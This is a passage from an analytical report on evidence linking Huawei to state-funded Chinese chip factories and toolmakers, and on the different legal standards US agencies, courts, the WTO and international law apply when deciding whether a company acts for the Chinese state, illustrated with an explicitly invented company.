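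The association published no evidence. Its members include ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which would see orders from new Chinese factories, so they were well placed to know. But they also include TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which have a commercial reason to complain about subsidised rivals. Neither Huawei nor the association immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Huawei is Building Secret Network for Chips, Trade Group Reportedly Warns*.

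In a reply quoted by Conservative Daily News (2023), BIS wrote that it was "no surprise" that Huawei, the memory maker Fujian Jinhua, the Shenzhen chip company PXW and others had sought substantial state support. BIS did not confirm that Huawei secretly controlled Fujian Jinhua or PXW.

### City funds in the registers

Four months later, Bloomberg published a fuller investigation, *China Secretly Transforms Huawei Into Most Powerful Chip War Weapon* (2023). Its reporters used Tianyancha, a commercial database of Chinese company registrations, and found that Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a fund the city government set up in 2019, had invested in about a dozen companies in the chip supply chain. Three ran factories with links to Huawei. The most important was probably SiCarrier, a toolmaker founded in 2021.

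In May 2025 DIGITIMES reported that the fund owned all of the Shenzhen factory companies, and that city asset regulators backed similar companies elsewhere. The table combines these ownership reports with the main evidence of a tie to Huawei.

| Company | Business | Reported state owner | Evidence of a tie to Huawei | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PXW (Pengxinwei), Shenzhen | Chip plant | Shenzhen's fund, 100% | A former Huawei executive runs it | December 2022 |
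| Pengxinxu (also called Pensun), Shenzhen | Chip plant | Shenzhen's fund, 100% | Press and industry reports | December 2024 |
| SwaySure, Shenzhen | Memory | Shenzhen's fund, 100% | Neighbouring site; reported joint memory plant | December 2024 |
| SiCarrier, Shenzhen | Chipmaking tools | Shenzhen's fund, share not reported | Patents from Huawei; engineers working on its projects | December 2024 |
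| Si'En, Qingdao | Chip plant | Qingdao's asset regulator | Press and industry reports | December 2024 |

If DIGITIMES is right, the state owns and controls the three Shenzhen factory companies, because a sole shareholder can appoint the board. This is much better evidence than there is for Megaspeed or Aivres. But an ownership register doesn't record who supplies a factory's engineers or buys its chips.

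City money is common in Chinese chipmaking. An investment vehicle backed by state companies in Wuxi is paying $834 million for 20% of a new plant run by Hua Hong, an established foundry, according to *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026). The Shenzhen companies are unusual because the city reportedly owns them outright and they had no experienced chipmaker as a shareholder. Somebody had to provide the expertise and a reason to expect customers. Huawei, based in the same city, is an obvious candidate, but that is an inference.

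The claim that the city acted for Huawei comes from people familiar with the matter, who told Bloomberg that the fund had direct orders to support China's chip efforts and Huawei specifically. No such order is public. Huawei denied getting government help to develop chip technology, calling the claim "speculation and conjecture based on information online". The fund and SiCarrier did not respond.

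### Engineers, executives and building sites

The staff evidence is strongest for PXW and SiCarrier. eeNews Europe's *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network* identifies PXW's head as a former Huawei executive. Someone familiar with SiCarrier told Bloomberg that it was hiring elite engineers to work directly on Huawei's projects in Shenzhen and nearby Dongguan, and telling recruits not to reveal whom they really worked for. If true, this is stronger evidence of a current link to Huawei than the executive's career, since an executive who leaves may cut ties with the company. But the executive's past is easier to check than the account of the engineers, which comes from one unnamed person.

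SwaySure's best-known recruits were veterans of the Japanese and Taiwanese memory industries, whom DIGITIMES credits with shaping the company's plans. Hiring them makes sense, since Huawei had little experience of making memory, but it means that an investigator would not have connected SwaySure to Huawei through staff careers alone.

Huawei also sends engineers to companies it openly buys from. Nikkei's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* describes a Huawei team arriving in Jiangyin to improve SJ Semiconductor, a chip-packaging company. Large manufacturers everywhere do this with weak suppliers. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Kharon, which sells data on sanctions risks, that Huawei "has the market position to fund startups and serve as their primary customer". Experts told Kharon that a supplier might hide a tie to Huawei because it feared US sanctions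 or losing investors, or because the government had told it to. Secrecy therefore doesn't show whether an arrangement is a commercial one or a state one.

In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three chip sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, where construction began in 2022. The newspaper identified one as Huawei's and the others as SiCarrier's and SwaySure's, and noted that they looked alike. Huawei has denied any connection with the two companies. The sites might look alike because they share an architect, a developer or a city planning office, each of which would be likely if the city had set aside land for chipmaking. Satellite images can show when construction began and how large it is, but a shared power supply or a pipe between two plants would be better evidence of joint operation.

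In August 2023, Bloomberg reporters read the names of Taiwanese contractors on workers' safety vests at a nearly finished site in Shenzhen, according to OODA Loop. One contractor, Cica-Huntek, had posted on its website that it had won contracts to build chemical supply systems for Pensun and PXW, as Mobile World Live's *Taiwan companies aiding Huawei chip build up* reports. A contractor has no obvious reason to invent such a customer, so this is good evidence that PXW was building a real factory, but it doesn't show who the factory was for.

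### How to read a patent record

Bloomberg also found Chinese patent office records showing that Huawei had transferred about a dozen patents to SiCarrier. Patent records are useful because companies file them for their own protection, often years before anyone asks about their partners.

| Part of the record | What it means | What it can show about two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The company or person asking for the patent, who will own it if the office grants it | Which company claimed the invention at the start |
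| Inventor | A person who helped devise it | Whether the same engineer appears under both companies, though many people share a name |
| Assignee | The company or person to whom an owner has transferred the rights | Who owns the invention now |
| Transfer date | The day the office registers the new owner | Whether the transfer came before or after a listing, an investment or a staff move |
| Joint filing | Two or more applicants on one application | That the companies agreed to share an invention before they filed |

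A joint patent filing is usually the best evidence of cooperation, because the partners must at least have agreed who owns the result. A patent transfer shows that two companies dealt with each other once, but the record normally leaves out the price and the reason.

Suppose Huawei files a patent application in 2020 naming engineers A and B, and transfers it to a toolmaker in 2022. In 2023 the toolmaker files its own application naming A and C. The most likely explanation is that A moved to the toolmaker and continued the same line of work there with Huawei's consent. If B still works at Huawei and appears on the toolmaker's applications in 2024 and 2025, continuing cooperation between the companies becomes more likely. An investigator would first have to establish that each repeated name refers to the same person, perhaps from conference papers or a professional profile.

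Chinese law provides another innocent reason for some patent transfers. An invention that an engineer makes within a year of leaving a company belongs to that company if it relates to the engineer's old job. A start-up that hires engineers from Huawei may therefore need Huawei to transfer a patent before it can safely use their work.

The patents that Huawei transferred to SiCarrier included soundproofing for electronic machines and designs for data centres, neither of which is a chipmaking process. Huawei owns more than 100,000 patents, so a dozen on these subjects could be a minor sale of patents it didn't want. Huawei called the idea of an in-depth chip partnership with SiCarrier "inconsistent with the facts", and the patents alone don't disprove that. They do show that the two companies had dealings, so a denial of any connection would be hard to accept.

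Huawei has transferred far more valuable rights to a company that it works with openly. In July 2024 the carmaker Seres announced that it would buy 919 trademarks and 44 design patents from Huawei for 2.5 billion yuan, according to Gabriella, in *SERES Group to acquire Huawei's AITO series trademarks, patents*. An appraiser had valued them at 10.23 billion, about four times as much. Huawei may accept a low price because it expects to profit from the partnership in some other way, so a cheap transfer does not show that it controls the recipient.

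The patent transfers to SiCarrier are stronger evidence when read with the other records. SiCarrier was the largest shareholder in Zetop, an optical equipment maker, and the second largest was the Changchun Institute of Optics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. SiCarrier, a young toolmaker, thus had a city government as an investor, a state laboratory as a business partner and patents from Huawei. A state-backed project to supply Huawei could plausibly be structured this way, but a toolmaker might also make these arrangements on its own to gain money, expertise and its largest possible customer.

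### What the US listings allege

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added PXW to the Entity List on 16 December 2022, saying that the company "represents a risk of diversion to a party on the BIS Entity List" (*Additions and Revisions to the Entity List*, 2022). BIS did not name that party, although in the same rule it named Huawei as a possible recipient of goods from another company, Yangtze Memory. Sources told DIGITIMES at the time that PXW was part of Huawei's supply chain. DIGITIMES also reported that PXW procures chipmaking equipment and materials, which would make it an intermediary as well as a would-be manufacturer.

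The other Shenzhen companies remained unlisted for two more years. In March 2024 Bloomberg's *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei's secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network* named Si'En, SwaySure, Pensun and the memory maker ChangXin as candidates for sanctions. BIS listed the first three on 2 December 2024, along with SiCarrier and six others, but left out ChangXin. By then SwaySure had existed for 33 months and had received almost nine months' public warning, enough time to bring forward some tool orders.

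This time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named Huawei. Its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) says the ten companies "pose a significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to support the Chinese government's goal of making advanced chips at home to modernise its military. As with Megaspeed, this is an allegation about risk. BIS did not say that Huawei owned or controlled the companies, and it cited no patents, staff records or share registers.

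For SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En, the listing also covers certain tools made outside the United States. BIS extended the same restriction to PXW and Fujian Jinhua that day. But for SwaySure and Pengxinxu, it promised to consider applications for less advanced equipment case by case, so being listed for a link to Huawei did not rule out every lawful purchase.

### How a dissected chip exposed the Sophgo link

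The strongest physical evidence of restricted technology reaching Huawei involves Sophgo, a private AI chip designer that is not known to belong to any city government. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, examined Huawei's Ascend 910B. It found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC, which was not supposed to make chips for Huawei. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that the die matched one Sophgo had ordered.

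The match is strong evidence because a foundry makes a separate set of masks, or stencils, for each design. Analysts can photograph the circuits in a finished product, and the foundry can compare them with designs in its files. A patent transfer may have several explanations, but a match shows that TSMC made the die inside a Huawei processor, though not how the die got there.

Sophgo said on its website that it had never had any direct or indirect business with Huawei. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* gives a reason to take the denial seriously. One of Sophgo's reported founders also runs Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines that depends on TSMC, so helping Huawei would have put a valuable business at risk. But Huawei's processor needs a die that fits its design, so Huawei is unlikely to have bought Sophgo's spare chips by chance. Somebody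 probably arranged for TSMC to make what Huawei needed, though no published record identifies that person.

TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and told the US government. Harrison's *The Chip Blockade Tightens* (2024) reports that in November 2024 Washington ordered TSMC to stop sending advanced chips of seven nanometres or less to China. On 16 January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sophgo and related companies to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore. Its reasons, given in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), include work on chips that help China develop advanced weapons, sales to Chinese public security bodies and "a risk of diversion to Huawei". The South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) describes the chip as "illegally incorporated" into Huawei's product, but BIS does not accuse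 Sophgo of delivering it.

Crypto News Navigator repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained 2.9 million TSMC dies through an intermediary. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for 1.45 million processors if none were faulty. Each processor's rated speed is about four-fifths of an H200's. Together they would have more computing power than all the Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved for China up to May 2026. The estimate is uncertain, and a shortage of memory may have kept Huawei from using every die.

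Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that in October 2025 TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C as well, along with older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Crypto News Navigator reports that the dies matched those TSMC had made before it stopped shipping. If so, Huawei was drawing on a stockpile rather than receiving new deliveries.

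A stockpile runs out, so Huawei has reason to want its own supply of memory. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, July 2026) reported that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were planning a memory plant in Shenzhen. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) describes the plant as part of an alleged network of at least 11 factories that Huawei runs behind state-owned fronts. Huawei denies this. The larger count of 11 does not confirm the association's 2023 warning, because it comes from a compilation of earlier press reports and analysts' posts.

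### The effort to build lithography machines

Lithography machines use light to project a chip's pattern onto a wafer. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows finer lines. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Chinese factories rely on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can print some advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times. This costs more and causes more defects.

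Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. The machine generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the government ran it and that former ASML engineers had built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's. They and a third source said Huawei was coordinating companies and state institutes across the country. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters.

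Public documents support some of the story. Government policy papers list signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan for foreign-trained chip experts. Patent filings show that a team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics, led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, applied for eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Because the applicant is a state institute, the filings directly show a public body working on the technology, but they do not connect the work to Huawei or to the Shenzhen laboratory. Neither Lin nor the institute commented.

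Reuters' sources said the team took parts from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand and used export-restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. They also said intermediaries sometimes hid the final buyer. Canon said it was unaware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. If the sources are right, a government project itself acquired restricted parts, but Reuters names no intermediary and provides no invoice.

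DUV machines are closer to practical use. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that the manufacturer was Shanghai Aishengna, which has 7 billion yuan of registered capital and two shareholders, both state-owned. Corporate and recruitment records show it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate that BIS added to the Entity List in December 2024. A source told Potkin that Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which has been on the list since 2022. None of the companies responded.

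If that source is right, engineers from two blacklisted companies now work for one that BIS does not appear to have listed. Hiring them would not bring the company under the Entity List restrictions on their former employers, or under the Affiliates Rule. Separate controls on supplying Chinese toolmakers would still apply to many of the parts the company needs.

Two months later the Financial Times reported that Huawei was funding lithography suppliers and pressing SMIC to try their tools. Li (2026), in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*, calls Huawei a central organiser of the effort. The leading machine reportedly contains Zeiss lenses of a kind the German company sells only to ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. Like the Sophgo die, such a lens could be traced, because a serial number might show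 which ASML machine it came from and who last owned it.

The state's interest is now more public. In May 2026 state television showed Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, hosting Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang at the company's chip laboratory in Shanghai (The Next Web, 2026). Ding heads the Communist Party commission that oversees the country's semiconductor strategy. In October Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV machines, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged the country still depended on DUV.

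The same month, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. The light sources in ASML's first machines for volume production produced about 250 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the start-up's device three to five years from mass production, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reaches a similar judgment about China's EUV effort as a whole. For the next few years, Huawei's output of AI chips will probably depend on DUV machines, many of them bought from ASML before the controls tightened.

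## What must be proved, and to whom, before a company is treated as an arm of the state?

When BIS listed SiCarrier and nine other companies in December 2024, it only had to point to a risk, not prove that Huawei owned them or that Beijing gave them orders. A prosecutor who charged someone with smuggling tools to SiCarrier would have to convince a jury that the defendant deliberately broke the law. A government that accused China before an international court would have to show that a state body was behind the particular purchase. Company records that easily meet one of these tests can fall far short of another.

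An invented company, Northlake Computing, illustrates the differences. Northlake rents out AI servers in an inland Chinese province. The province's asset regulator owns 34% of it, and the founder and two private investors own the rest. The founder spent ten years at a state-owned telecom operator. Northlake shares one server-cooling patent with a military-linked university on the Entity List. It recently bought 64 H200s from a Malaysian distributor that had no US licence to send them to China.

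Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for major changes such as a merger. The other shareholders have 66%, just short of two-thirds, so the province can block a merger, but it cannot appoint the board or order a purchase by itself. Northlake is therefore a state-invested company, unless a private agreement gives the province more power than the register shows.

### The Entity List

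To list a company under its *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company's activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Past and present activities count, as does a significant risk of future involvement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2008) adopted this wording for the list in August of that year. American lawyers know the phrase "specific and articulable facts" from a 1968 Supreme Court case about when a police officer may briefly stop and search someone for weapons. The officer needs more than a hunch but less than the evidence required for an arrest. The comparison with a trade restriction is loose, but BIS likewise doesn't have to conclude that a company has probably broken a rule.

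The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add a company to the list, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

BIS can find a significant risk because a foreign government has persistently blocked inspections, even if the company's own conduct isn't the problem. It also doesn't have to identify a diverted chip, as the Megaspeed listing shows.

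BIS can also act faster by notifying an individual exporter that a sale needs a licence because of "an unacceptable risk" that the buyer is an "agent, front, or shell company" for a listed company. This addresses shell-like affiliates more directly than the 50% ownership threshold does, because BIS can act on shared staff or addresses without knowing who holds the shares. BIS doesn't have to publish the notice, so outsiders may never learn what the evidence was.

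The committee could probably list Northlake. The company works with a listed university, has acquired H200s without a licence and rents computing to others. Together, these facts support a reasonable belief that the university might use the chips. The province's 34% stake would be weak grounds for listing by itself, because owning shares is not an activity.

### Civil penalties and the meaning of "knowledge"

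To impose a civil penalty, BIS has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that somebody broke a rule. If the accused company contests the charge, an administrative law judge hears the case and recommends a decision to the under secretary in charge of BIS. The statutory maximum penalty for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction.

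For a basic unlicensed export, BIS doesn't have to prove what the exporter knew. The Malaysian distributor is liable if it sent H200s to China without the required licence, even if a clerk misread the rules. Who owns Northlake doesn't affect that charge.

Other violations do depend on knowledge. Northlake itself broke US law if it bought the chips knowing that the distributor had exported them illegally. An exporter of less powerful servers may need a licence only if it knows that the buyer will use them for military purposes.

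"Knowledge" in the export rules is broader than certainty. It includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true or that something will happen. Investigators can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts they had or deliberately avoided learning more. In practice, a warning sign can become knowledge in four steps:

1. The exporter notices something that does not fit, such as a small office ordering a roomful of servers.
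2. BIS guidance tells the exporter to ask about it, and not to discourage the customer or its own sales staff from giving bad news.
3. A satisfactory answer, which the exporter should record, allows the sale to go ahead.
4. If the exporter gets no good answer and ships anyway, BIS can argue that it was aware of a high probability of a violation.

A buyer's state ties matter legally mainly at the first step. Northlake's patent with a military-linked university would give an exporter reason to ask who will use the servers. The founder's career would be a much weaker reason, since China's state telecom operators have employed hundreds of thousands of people. Neither fact amounts to knowledge of military use. But if Northlake also requested delivery to the university's campus and the exporter did not ask why, an investigator could argue that the exporter had avoided the answer.

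### What a criminal conviction requires

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the accused acted wilfully. An individual can be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison and fined up to $1 million. A jury usually decides the case unless the accused pleads guilty.

The Supreme Court explained in *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 firearms case, that to act wilfully a person must generally know that their conduct is unlawful, but need not know which rule forbids it. A distributor who knew the chips were going to Northlake but honestly believed that no licence was necessary would have a defence to the criminal charge, but could still owe a civil penalty.

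Internal messages are often the best evidence of wilfulness. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay more than $140 million and plead guilty to conspiring to break the export rules. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary had sold to an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. According to prosecutors, a sales manager in China told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese because the subject was too sensitive, which makes an innocent mistake hard to believe.

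In an ordinary smuggling case, prosecutors don't have to prove that the Chinese state played any role, so a conviction is strong evidence of an illegal export but may be no evidence of state direction. A conviction for acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, a separate American crime, would be much stronger evidence of the state's role, because prosecutors must prove that the accused agreed to operate in the United States under that government's "direction or control".

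### The Pentagon's list and the evidence judges accepted

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is the American test that deals most directly with state ties. The Pentagon must publish it every year through 2030 (Morrison Foerster, *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List*, 2026). The deputy secretary of defense made the latest determinations, which the department published in June (Department of Defense, 2026). Listed companies lose access to Pentagon and Homeland Security contracts and some Energy Department funding.

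A company can challenge its listing by the Pentagon in court, which gives outsiders a rare view of the evidence. The judge decides whether the Pentagon had "substantial evidence" that the company has military ties, not whether the company actually has them. Substantial evidence is enough that a reasonable mind might accept the conclusion, which can be less than a preponderance of the evidence.

The first important case concerned an older list with a different definition. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, in a two-page memo that misquoted the statute. The memo cited an award to the founder for building "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. In March, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the listing's effects in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*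 (2021).

More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the maker of a well-known chilli sauce. Contreras also reasoned that any modern phone company invests in 5G and AI, so such investments could not distinguish a military company. He read "affiliated with" as requiring effective control or common ownership, which the Pentagon had not shown. Nearly eight weeks later, Contreras (2021), in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, granted a second company a preliminary injunction. The government agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list that May.

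Congress had already created the present list with wider definitions, which cover companies that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Receiving state assistance through certain programmes counts towards this, as does having premises in a zone that promotes the policy. Judge Paul Friedman applied these definitions in 2025 when he upheld the listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, though he rejected much of the evidence against DJI.

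| Evidence | Company | What the trial judge decided |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's award and investment in 5G and AI | Xiaomi | Not enough to show affiliation |
| Sites, built or planned, in two military-civil fusion zones | Hesai | Enough for that part of the definition |
| A central state fund's stake, size unknown | DJI | Enough to show a stake, but not state ownership |
| An employee's past role in an industry ministry project | DJI | Not enough to show affiliation with the ministry |
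| Help with drafting a national drone safety standard | DJI | Not enough to show affiliation with the ministry |
| A 2019 plan to build in a fusion zone | DJI | Not enough to show a current tie |
| Official recognition that brought access to subsidies | DJI | Enough to show state assistance |

The ruling on ownership matters most for interpreting company registers. The Pentagon relied on commercial database reports showing that China Chengtong, a central state investment group, held a stake in DJI. DJI had written to say that Chengtong was no longer an investor, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) let the Pentagon prefer the database because DJI's letters were unsworn. However, Judge Friedman held that "owned" in the statute implies some control, and the Pentagon did not know the size of the stake or show that Chengtong took part in running the company. He did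 not need to consider DJI's argument for a 50% threshold.

The zone evidence failed partly because the Pentagon made mistakes. It appeared to conflate two development zones in Xi'an, and it implied that DJI's headquarters was in one of them, although the headquarters is in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away. DJI had admitted in its complaint that it rented an office in the relevant zone, but the judge could not rely on that admission because the Pentagon had left it out of its record.

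The evidence that succeeded did so because it fit the statute's wording, not because it was stronger proof of state control. In December 2020, China's main economic planning agency recognised DJI as one of 1,636 national technology centres, a status also given to makers of dishwashers and sausages. This recognition counted because the statute covers companies that receive assistance through science programmes run by the military planning apparatus, and the planning agency has a role in mobilising the economy for defence. A state fund's shareholding did not fit the statute's wording, although it sounds like a more serious link to the state.

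Friedman found that the Pentagon lacked evidence that the Chinese government controlled DJI, which leaves open whether better evidence exists. DJI (2025) overstated this finding when it said the decision confirmed that the government did not control it.

The Hesai case shows how little evidence a court may accept. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Judge Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the Pentagon's argument that any product with both civilian and military uses contributes to China's defence industry, because almost every product has some military use. He required a "substantial" military application. To show one, the Pentagon's lawyers relied mainly on one online article about laser sensors, which he accepted along with evidence of two government research projects.

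### What changed on appeal

Both companies partly succeeded on appeal in August 2026 but remain on the list. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding about state assistance, holding that it was reasonable to infer that DJI was receiving the benefits that came with its status. But the Pentagon had blacked out all its reasons for concluding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. Friedman had supplied reasons using evidence from elsewhere in the file, which a court may not do for an agency. The appeals court sent the case back to him, and he may now examine the classified reasons.

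Four days later Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Pentagon had violated Hesai's right to due process by making a final decision without first showing the company the unclassified evidence and letting it reply. The court left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrects the mistake, and did not rule on whether the evidence was good enough.

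Some of the judges' limits may not last, because Congress widened the definitions in December 2024. The amended statute covers companies "affiliated with" the central state-asset regulator, SASAC, and defines affiliation as a close formal or informal association. That is a much looser tie than the control Judge Contreras required in 2021. In June 2026 the Pentagon listed DJI again, partly for being "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC and directly affiliated with the industry ministry. The appeals court noted the new reasons but did not decide whether the facts support them.

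It is therefore uncertain whether the Pentagon could list Northlake. It can list only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, so we assume that Northlake has a sales office in California. Its founder's career resembles the personal ties that failed as proof in the DJI case. The patent is a single past collaboration, like DJI's work on the safety standard. A 34% stake is better evidence than a stake of unknown size, but the power it gives to block mergers may not be enough control to count as ownership.

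Under the amended statute, the Pentagon would probably argue that the provincial regulator connects Northlake indirectly to SASAC. Northlake could contest this because provincial regulators answer to their own governments. In the DJI case, the Pentagon treated an investment company belonging to Guangdong province as SASAC's, and DJI did not dispute it. If the Pentagon used the military-civil fusion route, it would still have to show that Northlake contributes to the defence industry, as the parties and judges have read the statute so far.

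### When does a company count as a "public body"?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) applies its subsidy rules to support from "a government or any public body", so it has to distinguish companies from governments. If a state-owned steelmaker sells cheap steel to a pipe factory, the discount can count as a subsidy only if the steelmaker is a public body or the government directed it to give the discount. The importing country's trade authority decides first, and the exporting country can challenge that decision before a WTO panel.

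The leading ruling is the WTO Appellate Body's March 2011 decision on China's challenge to American duties on pipes, tyres and sacks. The US Commerce Department had treated Chinese steel and rubber suppliers as public bodies mainly because the state owned most of their shares. A WTO panel agreed that government control was enough. The Appellate Body reversed that finding, holding that a public body must be an entity that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". Majority state ownership alone does not establish such authority.

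China lost the same argument about its state-owned commercial banks, where the evidence was different, and the Appellate Body accepted that the banks were carrying out a government function. Commerce had pointed to a law requiring banks to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy and to the government's role in appointing their managers. Washington has long objected to the broader ruling, arguing that it lets governments subsidise industries through companies they control.

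Northlake would almost certainly not be a public body. The province owns only a minority stake, and even full ownership would not be enough to prove that it was one. Northlake could qualify if a provincial regulation put it in charge of distributing subsidised computing to local companies, because it would then be carrying out government policy. The founder's career and the patent would not help show that it is a public body.

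### When does a company's purchase count as an act of China?

International law attributes the acts of government bodies to the state automatically. When Hubei's earthquake bureau bought restricted servers, the purchase was an act of China, whoever in the bureau approved it. The law normally treats a company as separate from the state, even if the state founded it or owns all its shares.

The usual test for companies comes from articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible for an act when whoever carries it out is acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. The instructions, direction or control must relate to the particular act, so general influence over a company is not enough. Another article makes a state responsible for the acts of companies that its law empowers to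 use governmental authority, when they are using that authority.

The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in Nicaragua v. United States in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for all their acts, because the evidence did not show that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they broke the law. By analogy, a province can finance a data-centre company, choose its site and praise its work without becoming responsible for the smuggling of the company's servers.

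An international court would need China's consent to hear such a case. The accusing government would also need to identify an international obligation that the purchase violated. American export controls are domestic law, and a Chinese company that breaks them has not necessarily put China in breach of a treaty. Even proof that the state directed a purchase might therefore not establish an international wrong.

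### Northlake under all six tests

| Test | Who decides | Likely result for Northlake |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Interagency committee | Listed, because of the patent and the unlicensed chips |
| Civil export penalty | BIS, after a hearing if contested | Liable if it knew the export was illegal |
| Criminal conviction | Usually a jury | Acquitted without evidence of wilfulness |
| Chinese military company | Pentagon, subject to court review | Uncertain; affiliation is arguable, but contribution needs evidence |
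| Public body | Trade authority, then a WTO panel | Not a public body |
| State responsibility | International court or tribunal | Purchase not attributable to China |

A company can pass a harder test and still fail an easier one. Suppose investigators find a letter in which the province instructs Northlake to buy the 64 chips for a government computing centre. The purchase would then probably be an act of China. But one order would not give Northlake governmental authority, so the company still might not be a public body. The letter doesn't mention an export licence, so a jury would also need other evidence that Northlake's managers knew the purchase was unlawful.

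Now suppose there is no letter, but the province raises its stake to 60%. Northlake becomes a state-owned enterprise, which strengthens the Pentagon's case that the state controls it but adds no evidence that the province ordered this purchase.

### Is the listing standard too low?

The best argument for the Entity List's low standard of proof is that BIS is trying to prevent a loss it cannot reverse. An American court has little chance of recovering a server once it is inside China, and if BIS waited for proof of diversion, the chips would often already be gone. A listing also doesn't send anyone to prison or confiscate what a company already owns, and suppliers can still apply for a licence.

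Speed matters because companies can react to a warning. In the Hesai case, the Pentagon argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties by "spinning off assets to create new entities" or concealing their owners. Garcia found this argument unconvincing for Hesai, a publicly traded company that the Pentagon had already listed once. The argument is more convincing for a privately held buyer with an empty office and a large order awaiting shipment. SwaySure, for example, had months of warning before its listing.

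Listing a company by mistake can also do it great harm. Xiaomi lost about $10 billion in market value in the month after the US government listed it, while its competitors' shares rose. That was partly because an executive order barred Americans from owning its shares. An Entity List entry would not do that, but it can cut a chip designer off from its foundry, which may leave the company with no business.

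The Xiaomi and DJI cases also show that officials make basic errors when assembling this kind of evidence. The misquoted statute and the confused zones became public because judges read the files. Entity List decisions get much less scrutiny. BIS usually publishes only a few sentences of reasons, and the same committee that listed a company decides whether to remove it. Congress has exempted these decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a textile company accused of using forced labour, because a challenger in its position must show that BIS clearly exceeded its legal powers.

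Defenders of the present system reply that much of the evidence comes from intelligence sources, which publication could expose. That risk justifies withholding some documents, but not public share registers, patents or procurement notices. BIS could list a company at once, then give it the unclassified evidence within a fixed period. The company would have a right to reply to officials who had not taken part in the decision. BIS could still act without warning, which prevention sometimes requires, and a company like Northlake would have a chance to show that its only work with the university was a cooling system.

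## How far can company registers, patents and careers prove state involvement?

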